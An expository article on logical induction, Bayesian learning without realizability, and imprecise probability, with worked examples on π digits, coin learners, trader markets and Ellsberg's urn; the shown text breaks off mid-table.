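# Imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism as successors to logical induction

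## Uncertainty about mathematics and about a world no hypothesis fits

Logical induction is a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI, introduced it in 2016. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. It represents a state of belief as a set of probability distributions, while the standard theory uses a single distribution. The idea has a longer history outside AI, where it is called imprecise probability, and Kosoy had already used it for prediction in a 2017 paper on "incomplete models".

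Both theories respond to limits of Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of rational belief. A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a range of possibilities and updates them by Bayes's theorem as evidence comes in. The account assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Most theorems about Bayesian learning also assume that the truth is among the possibilities the reasoner considers. A reasoner with limited time and memory cannot count on either assumption being true.

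### A distant digit of π

Let φ be the sentence "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7". The definition of π settles whether φ is true, and known algorithms would eventually produce the digit, but nobody can run them for long enough. A sensible person would give φ a probability of 10%, since there are ten digits and no known reason to favour one over another.

The axioms of probability rule that answer out. They give probability 1 to every logical truth, and they make the probabilities of incompatible statements add up. Suppose that A implies B. Then B can be true in two incompatible ways, with A or without it, so

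Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) ≥ Pr(A).

Suppose the digit is a 7. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, and every statement implies a theorem. In particular, 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, so Pr(φ) is at least Pr(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives Pr(φ) = 0. Either way, 10% is wrong. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues made this argument about the 87,653rd digit in *Logical Induction* (2016). The axioms require certainty about every consequence of one's beliefs, a property called logical omniscience.

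The complaint is old. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the remark and called the problem "entirely general", since it arises wherever one statement follows logically from another.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, such as the output of a known program that one has not yet run. Reasoning can remove it, whereas removing empirical uncertainty requires observation. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer whose program we know. If a hidden coin toss sets the input, we have to look at the coin to learn the output. But when the program computes whether some distant digit of π is even, we can work out the answer by reasoning, and observing the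 world doesn't help.

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, as a statement with "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had used computers to verify its 17 million lines by the next day. Nobody had observed anything new about the physical world, and the axioms of mathematics had not changed, so by the laws of probability anyone who accepted those axioms ought to have been certain of the hypothesis all along.

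One natural repair is to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967 and Paul Christiano another in 2014. The repair permits the answer of 10%, but it also permits 3% or 98%, because it doesn't constrain beliefs before the proof is found. A reasoner whose beliefs only have to become consistent eventually could be fully confident that a program outputs 0 on the input 7, and also fully confident that it outputs 1, until it runs the program. A good reasoner notices much earlier that the two claims exclude each other and keeps their total probability at or below 1.

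The classic defence of the probability axioms is that a person who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money for certain. But Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that only someone who knows all the consequences of their beliefs can avoid every Dutch book. Someone who has worked out a consequence you haven't can sell you a losing bet on it. Logical induction starts from a weaker requirement. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices on sentences that no efficiently computable trader can exploit for unbounded profit while risking only a bounded amount.

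### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The other difficulty has nothing to do with mathematics as such, and a coin is enough to produce it. A hypothesis, in the Bayesian sense, is an account of the world definite enough to give a probability to every possible observation. The prior P(h) is the probability that the learner gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data. The posterior P(h | e) is its probability after evidence e, and Bayes's theorem connects the two:

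P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses, with a prior above zero.

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 25% of the time and that it lands heads 75% of the time, and gives each a prior of 1/2. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% hypothesis by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After any number of flips, the odds are therefore 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails.

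| Surplus of heads | Odds for "75% heads" | Posterior for "75% heads" | Forecast for next flip being heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 74.8% |
| −5 | 1 to 243 | 0.4% | 25.2% |

It takes 25 flips on average to reach a surplus of five in either direction, so the learner is soon more than 99% sure of something false. More data do not help, because the surplus is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal chance, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, there is about a 96% chance that the odds are at least 729 to 1 for one of the two wrong hypotheses.

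The favoured hypothesis keeps changing. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of coin and shows that, with probability 1, the posterior of each false hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to 1 and arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) proves a related result for a learner with two models, one covering a range of biases below one half and the other a range above it, with neither range reaching one half. At any given time after many tosses, each model's posterior is near 0 or near 1, with equal probability. This learner would have forecast better if it had never updated, because its initial forecast of 50% was correct and its later forecasts are correct only when it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails.

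Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) described the general phenomenon. It showed that under certain conditions a posterior built on a wrong model ends up confined to a set that may contain several hypotheses, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges. Cosma Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) explains that this set consists of the hypotheses nearest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average rate at which data from the true process build up log odds against a hypothesis. Here 25% and 75% are equally near to 50%, so the posterior swings between them forever. If 75% is replaced by 70%, the tie disappears and the learner settles permanently on 70% heads. Autzen calls the untied case much more benign, and it is more stable, but the learner still becomes sure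 of a false hypothesis.

To see what this costs in decisions one needs the notion of regret, the gap between a stated benchmark reward and the reward the learner obtains. Over T rounds,

R_T = B_T − E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

where B_T is the benchmark's total, r_t is the learner's reward in round t and E stands for expected value. The benchmark matters a great deal, and two results about "low regret" may be talking about different things. Suppose that before every flip the learner may pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads. Someone who knows that the coin is fair declines every time and earns nothing, so take B_T = 0. Our learner buys whenever heads are in the lead, which is about half of the time, and loses 10 cents on average with each ticket. Its expected regret is close to 5 cents a round, or nearly $500 over 10,000 rounds. Regret that grows in proportion to T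 means that the learner's average performance never catches up with the benchmark's.

If the same learner also has a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, with a prior of one in a thousand, the odds on it are about even after 48 flips that split evenly, and nearly 1,800 to 1 in its favour after 100 such flips. Bengio and colleagues state the general theorem that the posterior converges to the truth with probability 1 if the learner has a countable list of distinct hypotheses, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that distribution is on the list with a positive prior. The theorem depends almost entirely on the last of these conditions, which is called realizability.

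Adding more hypotheses may not solve the problem. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on infra-Bayesianism, gives an example in which even a continuum of hypotheses is not enough. The learner starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, so it forecasts heads with probability (number of heads + 1)/(number of flips + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time, a simple pattern that no fixed bias describes. At the end of every long run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that has just stopped appearing, and it then corrects itself too slowly during the next run.

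Some guarantees survive without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian's total prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, never exceeds that of any hypothesis h on the list by more than log(1/P(h)). For the learner with two hypotheses, this limit is one bit over all time. But the bound only guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the better of its two hypotheses, and each of them loses about 0.2 bits per flip compared with the forecast of 50%.

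### Why a bounded reasoner has both problems

One can always add a missing hypothesis about coins, but a reasoner that is part of the world it studies often cannot add the one it is missing. An exact model of that world would include an exact model of the reasoner, and, as Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." The same problem arises with other agents at least as powerful as the reasoner and with any computation it doesn't have time to run.

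The failure can occur even when the reasoner knows the right theory. It might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be unable to work out what they predict. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, counts this case as non-realizable too, because only hypotheses the learner can compute efficiently matter. In this case, a gap in the hypothesis list and uncertainty about the output of a computation are the same problem.

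Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the theorems of a sufficiently rich theory, so a computable prior over mathematical claims leaves out the truth from the beginning. Demski and Garrabrant write that when a reasoner with such a prior conditions on one proved theorem after another, its beliefs "wildly oscillate" and do not approach reasonable estimates. The coin learner's beliefs behave the same way as it conditions on flips.

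*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the term irreflexivity for the principle that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than its own. It quotes Kosoy's description of the consequence, that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, since every hypothesis they hold is simple. The essay also shows how a stronger agent can profit from this. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two unrelated yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and will ask Bob one of them. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. He assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain 5 cents and takes the bet. But Omega foresees what Bob would say to each question and picks one that he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob is right on both only a quarter of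 the time, so his true expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents.

It is disputed how far irreflexivity limits learning. A commenter on the essay proposed a learner that must find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. One function gives the size of the largest group of mutually connected points, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections at all. As far as anyone knows, both are infeasible to compute on large graphs in general. But the learner can submit a graph of n points with every pair connected, which the first function labels n and the second labels 1. So a learner can sometimes find out which hypothesis is true without simulating it. Another participant conceded the point but called such cases contrived, and judged it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that was feasible to learn and also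 contained an exact description of the universe. Nobody in the exchange offered a theorem either way. The judgement seems right for the physical world, though less obviously so for narrow tasks.

### Two players who learn each other

In game theory, realizability is usually called the grain of truth assumption, and there it can fail for a more fundamental reason than lack of memory. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) ask whether two players, Alice and Bob, can both achieve low regret when neither knows the other's strategy and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H.

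Suppose the game is matching pennies, in which each player shows a coin and Alice wins if the two sides match. Let H contain every strategy that shows heads with some fixed probability in each round. To do well against all of H, Alice has to keep count of Bob's choices and lean towards the side he shows more often. Her play then depends on earlier rounds, so her strategy is outside H and none of Bob's hypotheses describes her. If we enlarge H to include players who keep count, a good player must be able to exploit them too, which may take a strategy outside the larger class. Computing time causes the same problem. If H contains every program that decides within a certain time, a learner that works by testing all of those programs needs more time than that. And if each player runs the other's program to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

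The grain of truth problem is to find a natural and general class H that contains a learner able to do well against the whole class. A well-known partial solution is the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. When a definite answer would lead to paradox, it answers at random. Agents that use a reflective oracle can reason about each other without contradiction. But Demski and Garrabrant observe that these agents need unlimited processing power and so know all the consequences of their beliefs, which brings back logical omniscience. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still described the general problem as open.

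Learning theorists' standard approach to unrealizable problems is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only about the same performance as the best strategy in a given class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, this approach has not extended well beyond simple settings. In reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what happens next, it usually requires a prohibitive amount of data.

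The successors of logical induction use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The learner assigns no probabilities to what such a hypothesis leaves open, which is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. For example, a learner could suppose that every flip lands heads with some chance between 25% and 75%, without saying how likely each value in that range is. The fair coin fits this description, and so does a coin whose bias drifts within the range. The learner now has a true hypothesis, though a less informative one. The 60-cent ticket is now worth anything from 25 to 75 cents, so the learner needs a further rule to decide whether to buy it.

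Partial hypotheses look suited to mathematics as well, where a reasoner may know that a program's output is always even and have no idea which even number comes next. It remains to be seen whether sets of distributions handle uncertainty about mathematics better than logical inductors do, or only move the difficulty to another place. "Better" could mean at least four things here:

- Accuracy on unproved sentences. The reasoner should give about 10% to a far digit of π being a 7, and should respect relations between claims before it can prove either of them.
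- Guarantees in finite time. A promise about the limit is compatible with any amount of error during the period in which someone is using the forecasts.
- Good decisions. Accurate probabilities do not by themselves settle what to do, and a bound on regret is only as good as its benchmark.
- Feasible computation. An algorithm that needs more steps than anyone can run leaves a bounded reasoner where it was.

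Garrabrant and colleagues concede three of the four limitations. Their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and makes no decisions, and its guarantees either hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take to hold.

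## What logical induction guarantees and what it leaves out

A logical inductor prices each mathematical sentence daily as if it were a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a program can produce prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and they derive many desirable properties from this one condition.

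### The parts of the market

The facts come from a deductive process, a program that lists finitely many sentences on each "day" (step) and never withdraws one, so the set D_n for day n contains all the earlier sets. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. A theorem is supposed to have a high price long before the process lists it.

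The price of φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1. Traders can buy or sell any number of shares at that price.

A trader is a program that, for each day n, writes an order to buy or sell shares of finitely many sentences. The number of shares of each sentence can depend on all prices through day n. If a share of φ costs 40 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents, buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ costs a net 60 cents. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

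A trader can make money without any information about which sentences are true. Suppose it compares the price of a sentence φ with that of "not not φ", buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other. The two sentences have the same truth value, so the trader gains from any gap between the prices.

The amounts in an order must vary continuously with the prices, because the orders and the prices depend on each other. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy χ at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, it would trade at every price. A continuous order that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, in a theorem they call Paradox Resistance, that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, converge to 50 cents.

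To tell whether a trader is winning, we have to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. It may contain a contradiction that no proof has yet exposed. In each plausible world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus $1 for every share of a true sentence it has bought, minus $1 for every such share it has sold.

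A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. This means that its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible winnings have no limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

The definition also counts gains from shares that never pay out individually. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is in the list of theorems, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase.

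### Buying theorems at 80 cents

Suppose an efficient program can write down theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on whose proofs are very long, and the market prices φ_n at 80 cents on day n. A trader buys one share, holds it until the proof appears, collects a dollar, and then buys a share of that day's theorem. It earns 20 cents each round. While the trader waits for a proof, its latest share is worthless in some plausible world.

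| Rounds completed | Lowest plausible value with one share held | Highest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$0.80 | $0.20 |
| 1 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| 100 | $19.20 | $20.20 |

The lowest value never falls below −80 cents and the highest grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing these theorems at 80 cents.

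The trader needs to wait. If it bought a share every day instead, and the proof of φ_n appeared on day 2^n, then by day 1,000 it would have spent $800 and collected on only nine theorems. In a plausible world where all the other sentences are false, it would be down $791, and its losses would keep growing without limit. It would therefore not count as exploiting the market, even though every share it bought would eventually pay.

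Because "buy at 80 cents or less" is not a continuous rule, the formal version of the trader buys a full share at 80 cents or below, nothing at 90 cents or above, and a proportionate amount in between, such as half a share at 85 cents. It also never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Similar traders exist for every other margin, so the price must approach $1.

But the trader exploits the market only if the mistake recurs forever. If the market underprices a million theorems in this way and then corrects itself, the trader makes at most $200,000, which doesn't count as exploitation because it is finite.

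### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm starts from a list of all efficient traders. To build the list without having to find out which programs are fast, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. It runs each program for as long as the limit allows, and a program that has not finished by then places no order.

Next, the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down the orders of the copy with budget b so that its losses cannot exceed b dollars in any plausible world. It then adds up all the copies, giving the weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with budget b. The combined trader can lose at most

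Σ_k Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × b = 2 dollars.

If trader k exploits the market, its losses stay within some budget b, so its copy with that budget has unlimited gains. The combined trader gets a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on the other copies, so it exploits the market too. To rule out exploitation by every efficient trader, it is therefore enough to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit. Trader k starts trading only on day k, which helps keep each day's sum finite.

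The prices come from a fixed-point argument. Let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the combined trader orders at a given set of prices, and adjust each price by the rule

new price of φ = old price of φ + T(φ), cut off at 0 and 1.

The rule is continuous because the orders change continuously with prices. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself, so the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader only buys sentences that cost $1 and only sells sentences that cost $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world.

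For a single sentence this is easy to do by hand. A trader that orders 0.7 − p shares at price p buys below 70 cents and sells above. The adjusted price is p + 0.7 − p = 0.7 whatever p was, so the market sets the price at 70 cents. If a second trader orders 0.3 − p shares, and the first has weight 3/4 and the second 1/4, the combined order is 0.6 − p and the price is 60 cents. At that price, the first trader buys 0.075 shares and the second sells 0.075, so they are betting against each other. One of them loses when the sentence is proved or disproved. A trader that keeps losing approaches its budget limit and has less and less effect on later prices.

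A computer cannot always find the exact fixed point, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below $1, so neither it nor any of the traders it combines exploits the market.

### What follows from the criterion

The theorems below hold for every logical inductor over a consistent set of axioms. Their proofs mostly resemble the argument about the 80-cent trader, showing that if a market lacked the property in the theorem, some efficient trader could make a steady profit.

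The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining more than 20 cents each time. By the Limit Coherence theorem, the limiting prices P_∞ also obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, and when two sentences are incompatible, the price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B. Conditioning a computable prior on one theorem after another does not guarantee this.

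Provability Induction generalises the 80-cent example. If an efficient program lists theorems φ_1, φ_2, …, then P_n(φ_n) converges to 1, and if it lists refutable sentences, the price converges to 0. This holds however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. Let φ_n be the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Running the program on input n proves φ_n, but the run may finish long after day n. The price of φ_n on day n still approaches $1 as n grows.

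The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on input n also come to add up to $1, even if nobody can tell which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any fixed number of sequences of sentences, provided that exactly one of the nth sentences is true for every n. This meets the requirement that a reasoner respect the relations between claims before it can prove any of them, though again only from some unspecified day onwards.

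The theorem Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies covers the digits of π. A sequence of sentences that the axioms eventually settle is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences converges to p under every efficient method of selecting infinitely many of them, including methods that react continuously to the market's prices. The price P_n(φ_n) then converges to p. The two-hypothesis coin learner would not meet this guarantee, because its forecasts keep returning to the neighbourhood of 25% and 75%. If the sentences behave like fair coin flips, a trader can buy near 25 cents and sell near 75 cents, gaining about 25 cents per share on average.

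On day n, the paper's example uses the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) rather than the nth digit, which an efficient trader has time to compute. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any function in ordinary arithmetic. Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) is too large to write out in decimal. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" converges to 10 cents along the sequence. The price of each individual sentence still goes to $0 or $1 eventually, when the digit becomes known. The theorem does not imply that the price of such a sentence about any particular far digit, such as the 10^100th, is near 10 cents on any particular day.

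If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, Non-Dogmatism guarantees that its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader that buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect unlimited shares, and there would always be a plausible world in which the sentence is true and each share is worth a dollar.

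If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the market's limiting price for that statement is below $1. But for any computable function f, the price on day n of the finite version, "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols", converges to $1.

The last of these results concerns ordinary prediction. The universal semimeasure M is Ray Solomonoff's idealised predictor, which considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can run it. To compare it with a logical inductor, add symbols b_1, b_2, … that the axioms do not mention, and let them stand for a sequence of observed bits. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that for every finite string of bits σ,

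P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

On a logarithmic scale, the total prediction error of the limiting prices P_∞ exceeds Solomonoff's by at most the constant log(1/C) on every sequence. The reverse inequality fails because P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, and M does not. However, this theorem is about P_∞, which the daily prices only approach.

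### In what sense this avoids realizability

The convergence theorem for Bayesian learners assumes that the true distribution is among the learner's hypotheses. The theorems about logical inductors require a computable deductive process and consistent axioms, but they don't require any trader to contain an accurate model of mathematics, or the facts to come from any probability distribution.

This works partly because a trader can contribute a single piece of knowledge, whereas each hypothesis in an ordinary Bayesian mixture has to predict everything. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" predicts nothing, but it still removes one kind of error from the prices. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which studies a different way to estimate mathematical quantities, describes a logical inductor as giving weights to algorithms that assign probabilities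 and adjusting the weights as proofs arrive. This describes the learning fairly but omits that most traders have no probabilities of their own. The paper contrasts this inductive method, which relies on what has worked before, with its own aim of reasoning deductively from the structure of a problem.

The guarantee holds only against traders in the chosen class. The algorithm takes far longer to run than these traders, so it is outside the class, which avoids the circularity of two equally powerful players trying to learn each other. A trader with enough time to compute the digits at Ackermann positions could buy the true sentences at 10 cents and gain 90 cents on each. This seems a reasonable limitation, since no bounded reasoner can be safe against opponents with unlimited time. But the criterion therefore replaces the assumption about the truth with a choice of opponents, and the theorem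 on pseudorandom sentences also assumes that no trader in the class can predict them.

### No useful time bounds

All the guarantees about P_n(φ_n) are asymptotic. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the price stays within that margin, but there is no limit on how late that day may be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on any finite number of days. The criterion alone therefore guarantees nothing to a forecaster who needs an answer by a certain date. For example, a logical inductor could price every sentence at 0 for the first billion days.

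The algorithm in "Logical Induction" improves only slightly on the criterion, by bounding how much each trader can gain. For any one copy of a trader, the algorithm's combined trader loses at most $2 on everything else and gains less than $1 in total, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the 80-cent trader is 100th in the list, which is optimistically early for a program of any complexity, and has a budget of $1. Its gains are then limited to about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars, or 3.8 × 10^31 rounds at 20 cents each. Each round lasts until a proof appears, which can take more than a day.

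No logical inductor has a computable bound on how long its prices for theorems take to get close to $1 and stay there. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem φ had a price above 1 − ε from day f(φ, ε) onwards. Then we could decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a positive whole number b and a day after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1 by Non-Dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, so f cannot exist.

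This rules out a single computable bound for all theorems. Bounds may still exist for restricted classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggested studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve the convergence rates for logical inductors.

A related question is how fast Solomonoff's predictor learns. If a program of k bits generates an entire sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong next bits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, which is about 14 plus a constant for a 20-bit program. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives the first quantitative bounds on how fast a suitably normalised predictor learns a rule that only some bits follow, for instance when every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the others are arbitrary. These bounds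 grow exponentially in k, and it is not known whether a polynomial bound holds. A bound of 2^k would already be about a million for k = 20. Mathematics resembles the partial case more than the complete one, because a reasoner finds patterns in some families of sentences and none in others. The result doesn't transfer to logical inductors, but it suggests that slow rates are not only a defect of the market construction.

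### Wasted computation and missing decisions

The algorithm's running time is not well defined until one fixes the order in which it lists traders and fractions. Whatever the order, it tests each candidate set of prices against all truth assignments to the sentences in the day's trades. With 50 sentences there are 2^50 assignments, more than a quadrillion, and the algorithm may have to reject a vast number of candidates before finding one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, as a model of ideal reasoning that might inspire practical methods. They propose trying it in a limited domain with very simple traders and approximate prices, and call the result an empirical question. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also concede that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not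 very transparent".

Users also cannot direct the algorithm toward particular questions. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would want to spend computing time on sentences that bear on it. The algorithm works through its list of traders regardless, and has no way of choosing what to compute next.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example in which one might want to act on logical probabilities. Two programs that can read each other's source code play a game where each can cooperate or defect. One program tries to prove that the other will cooperate, and it needs some degree of confidence while it is still searching for a proof. Levine presents logical induction as "one answer". It gives a price for φ, the claim that the opponent cooperates, but no rule for what the program should do when that price is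 60 cents. The obvious rule, choosing the action with the highest expected reward, has a difficulty.

To compare its actions, a deterministic program has to work out what would happen if it took each of them, though it will take only one. If it is going to choose a, then "I choose b" is a false statement about a known computation, and asking what would follow from it is a counterpossible question, one about the consequences of something logically impossible. Mathematicians often answer such questions. Before 1994, they could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, any conclusion follows in formal logic from its being false.

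A logical inductor can estimate the probability of reward given b as P_n(reward and b) / P_n(b). But the price of b tends to 0 if the program provably won't choose it, and the ratio of two tiny prices is very sensitive to error. If the prices are 0.1 cents and 0.2 cents, the ratio is 50%, but an error of 0.1 cents in the first price can change it to 0% or 100%. Garrabrant and colleagues have to cap such ratios at 1, because an early market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. They expect the ratios to be reasonable while a proof is still a long way off, but they haven't proved this.

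### One number for every state of evidence

A separate complaint is that a single price can be more precise than the evidence supports. Even a logical inductor that converged quickly and ran on a laptop would assign exactly one number to each sentence, and that number would not show how much reasoning supported it. In the example with two traders, the price was 60 cents because one trader pushed it towards 70 and the other towards 30, but it would also have been 60 if both had agreed on that price.

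On any day, the constructed market gives nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences, so a sentence that no active trader has mentioned has a price of 0, and so does its negation. A sentence can therefore have a price of 0 either because it has been refuted or because it hasn't come up. The criterion allows any price on a single day, so it gives no reason to prefer another number. For sentences that the axioms never settle, Non-Dogmatism rules out only 0 and 1 as limiting prices.

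One reply is that other prices show the strength of the evidence. Suppose the truth of every sentence in one block depends on whether the same far digit of π is even, while each sentence in another block depends on a different digit. Each sentence may cost 50 cents, but the conjunction of two sentences should cost about 50 cents in the first block and about 25 cents in the second, so the market does represent the difference. This reply is good once the market has learned how the sentences are related, but it is less convincing early on, when the prices of conjunctions are as arbitrary as all the others.

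The proofs also depend on the single price. The 80-cent trader profits because the market must buy and sell at the same price. If a reasoner instead offered to buy each φ_n at 50 cents and sell it only at $1, the trader could not profit, but the reasoner would have committed itself to very little about whether φ_n is true.

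## Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

Imprecise probability represents a state of belief as a credal set, a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions, and derives separate buying and selling prices from it. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the credal set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. As Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities*, the reasoner believes whatever holds for every member, and some questions about the reasoner's beliefs have no answer because the members disagree.

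The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set C gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The lower expectation of a quantity f is its smallest expected value:

E_low(f) = min over p in C of E_p(f).

The worst-case rule, also called maximin, is to choose the action with the highest lower expectation of reward. If a coin's chance of heads lies between 25% and 75%, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads has a lower expectation of 25 cents. At a price of 60 cents, buying the ticket has an expected loss of 35 cents in the worst case, and selling it has an expected loss of 15 cents in the worst case, so the agent declines to do either. An agent with a single probability always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, because the two sides have opposite expected values.

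Lower expectations do not add up in the usual way. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails each have a lower expectation of 25 cents, but the pair pays a dollar for certain. In general,

E_low(f + g) ≥ E_low(f) + E_low(g),

and the inequality is strict when one bet makes up for the other's bad cases. Most of what is distinctive about the worst-case rule, including its main difficulty, comes from this effect.

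### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a choice problem that has become the standard argument for credal sets. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays 1. Red has probability 1/3, black has a probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b.

| The bet wins on | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
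|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |

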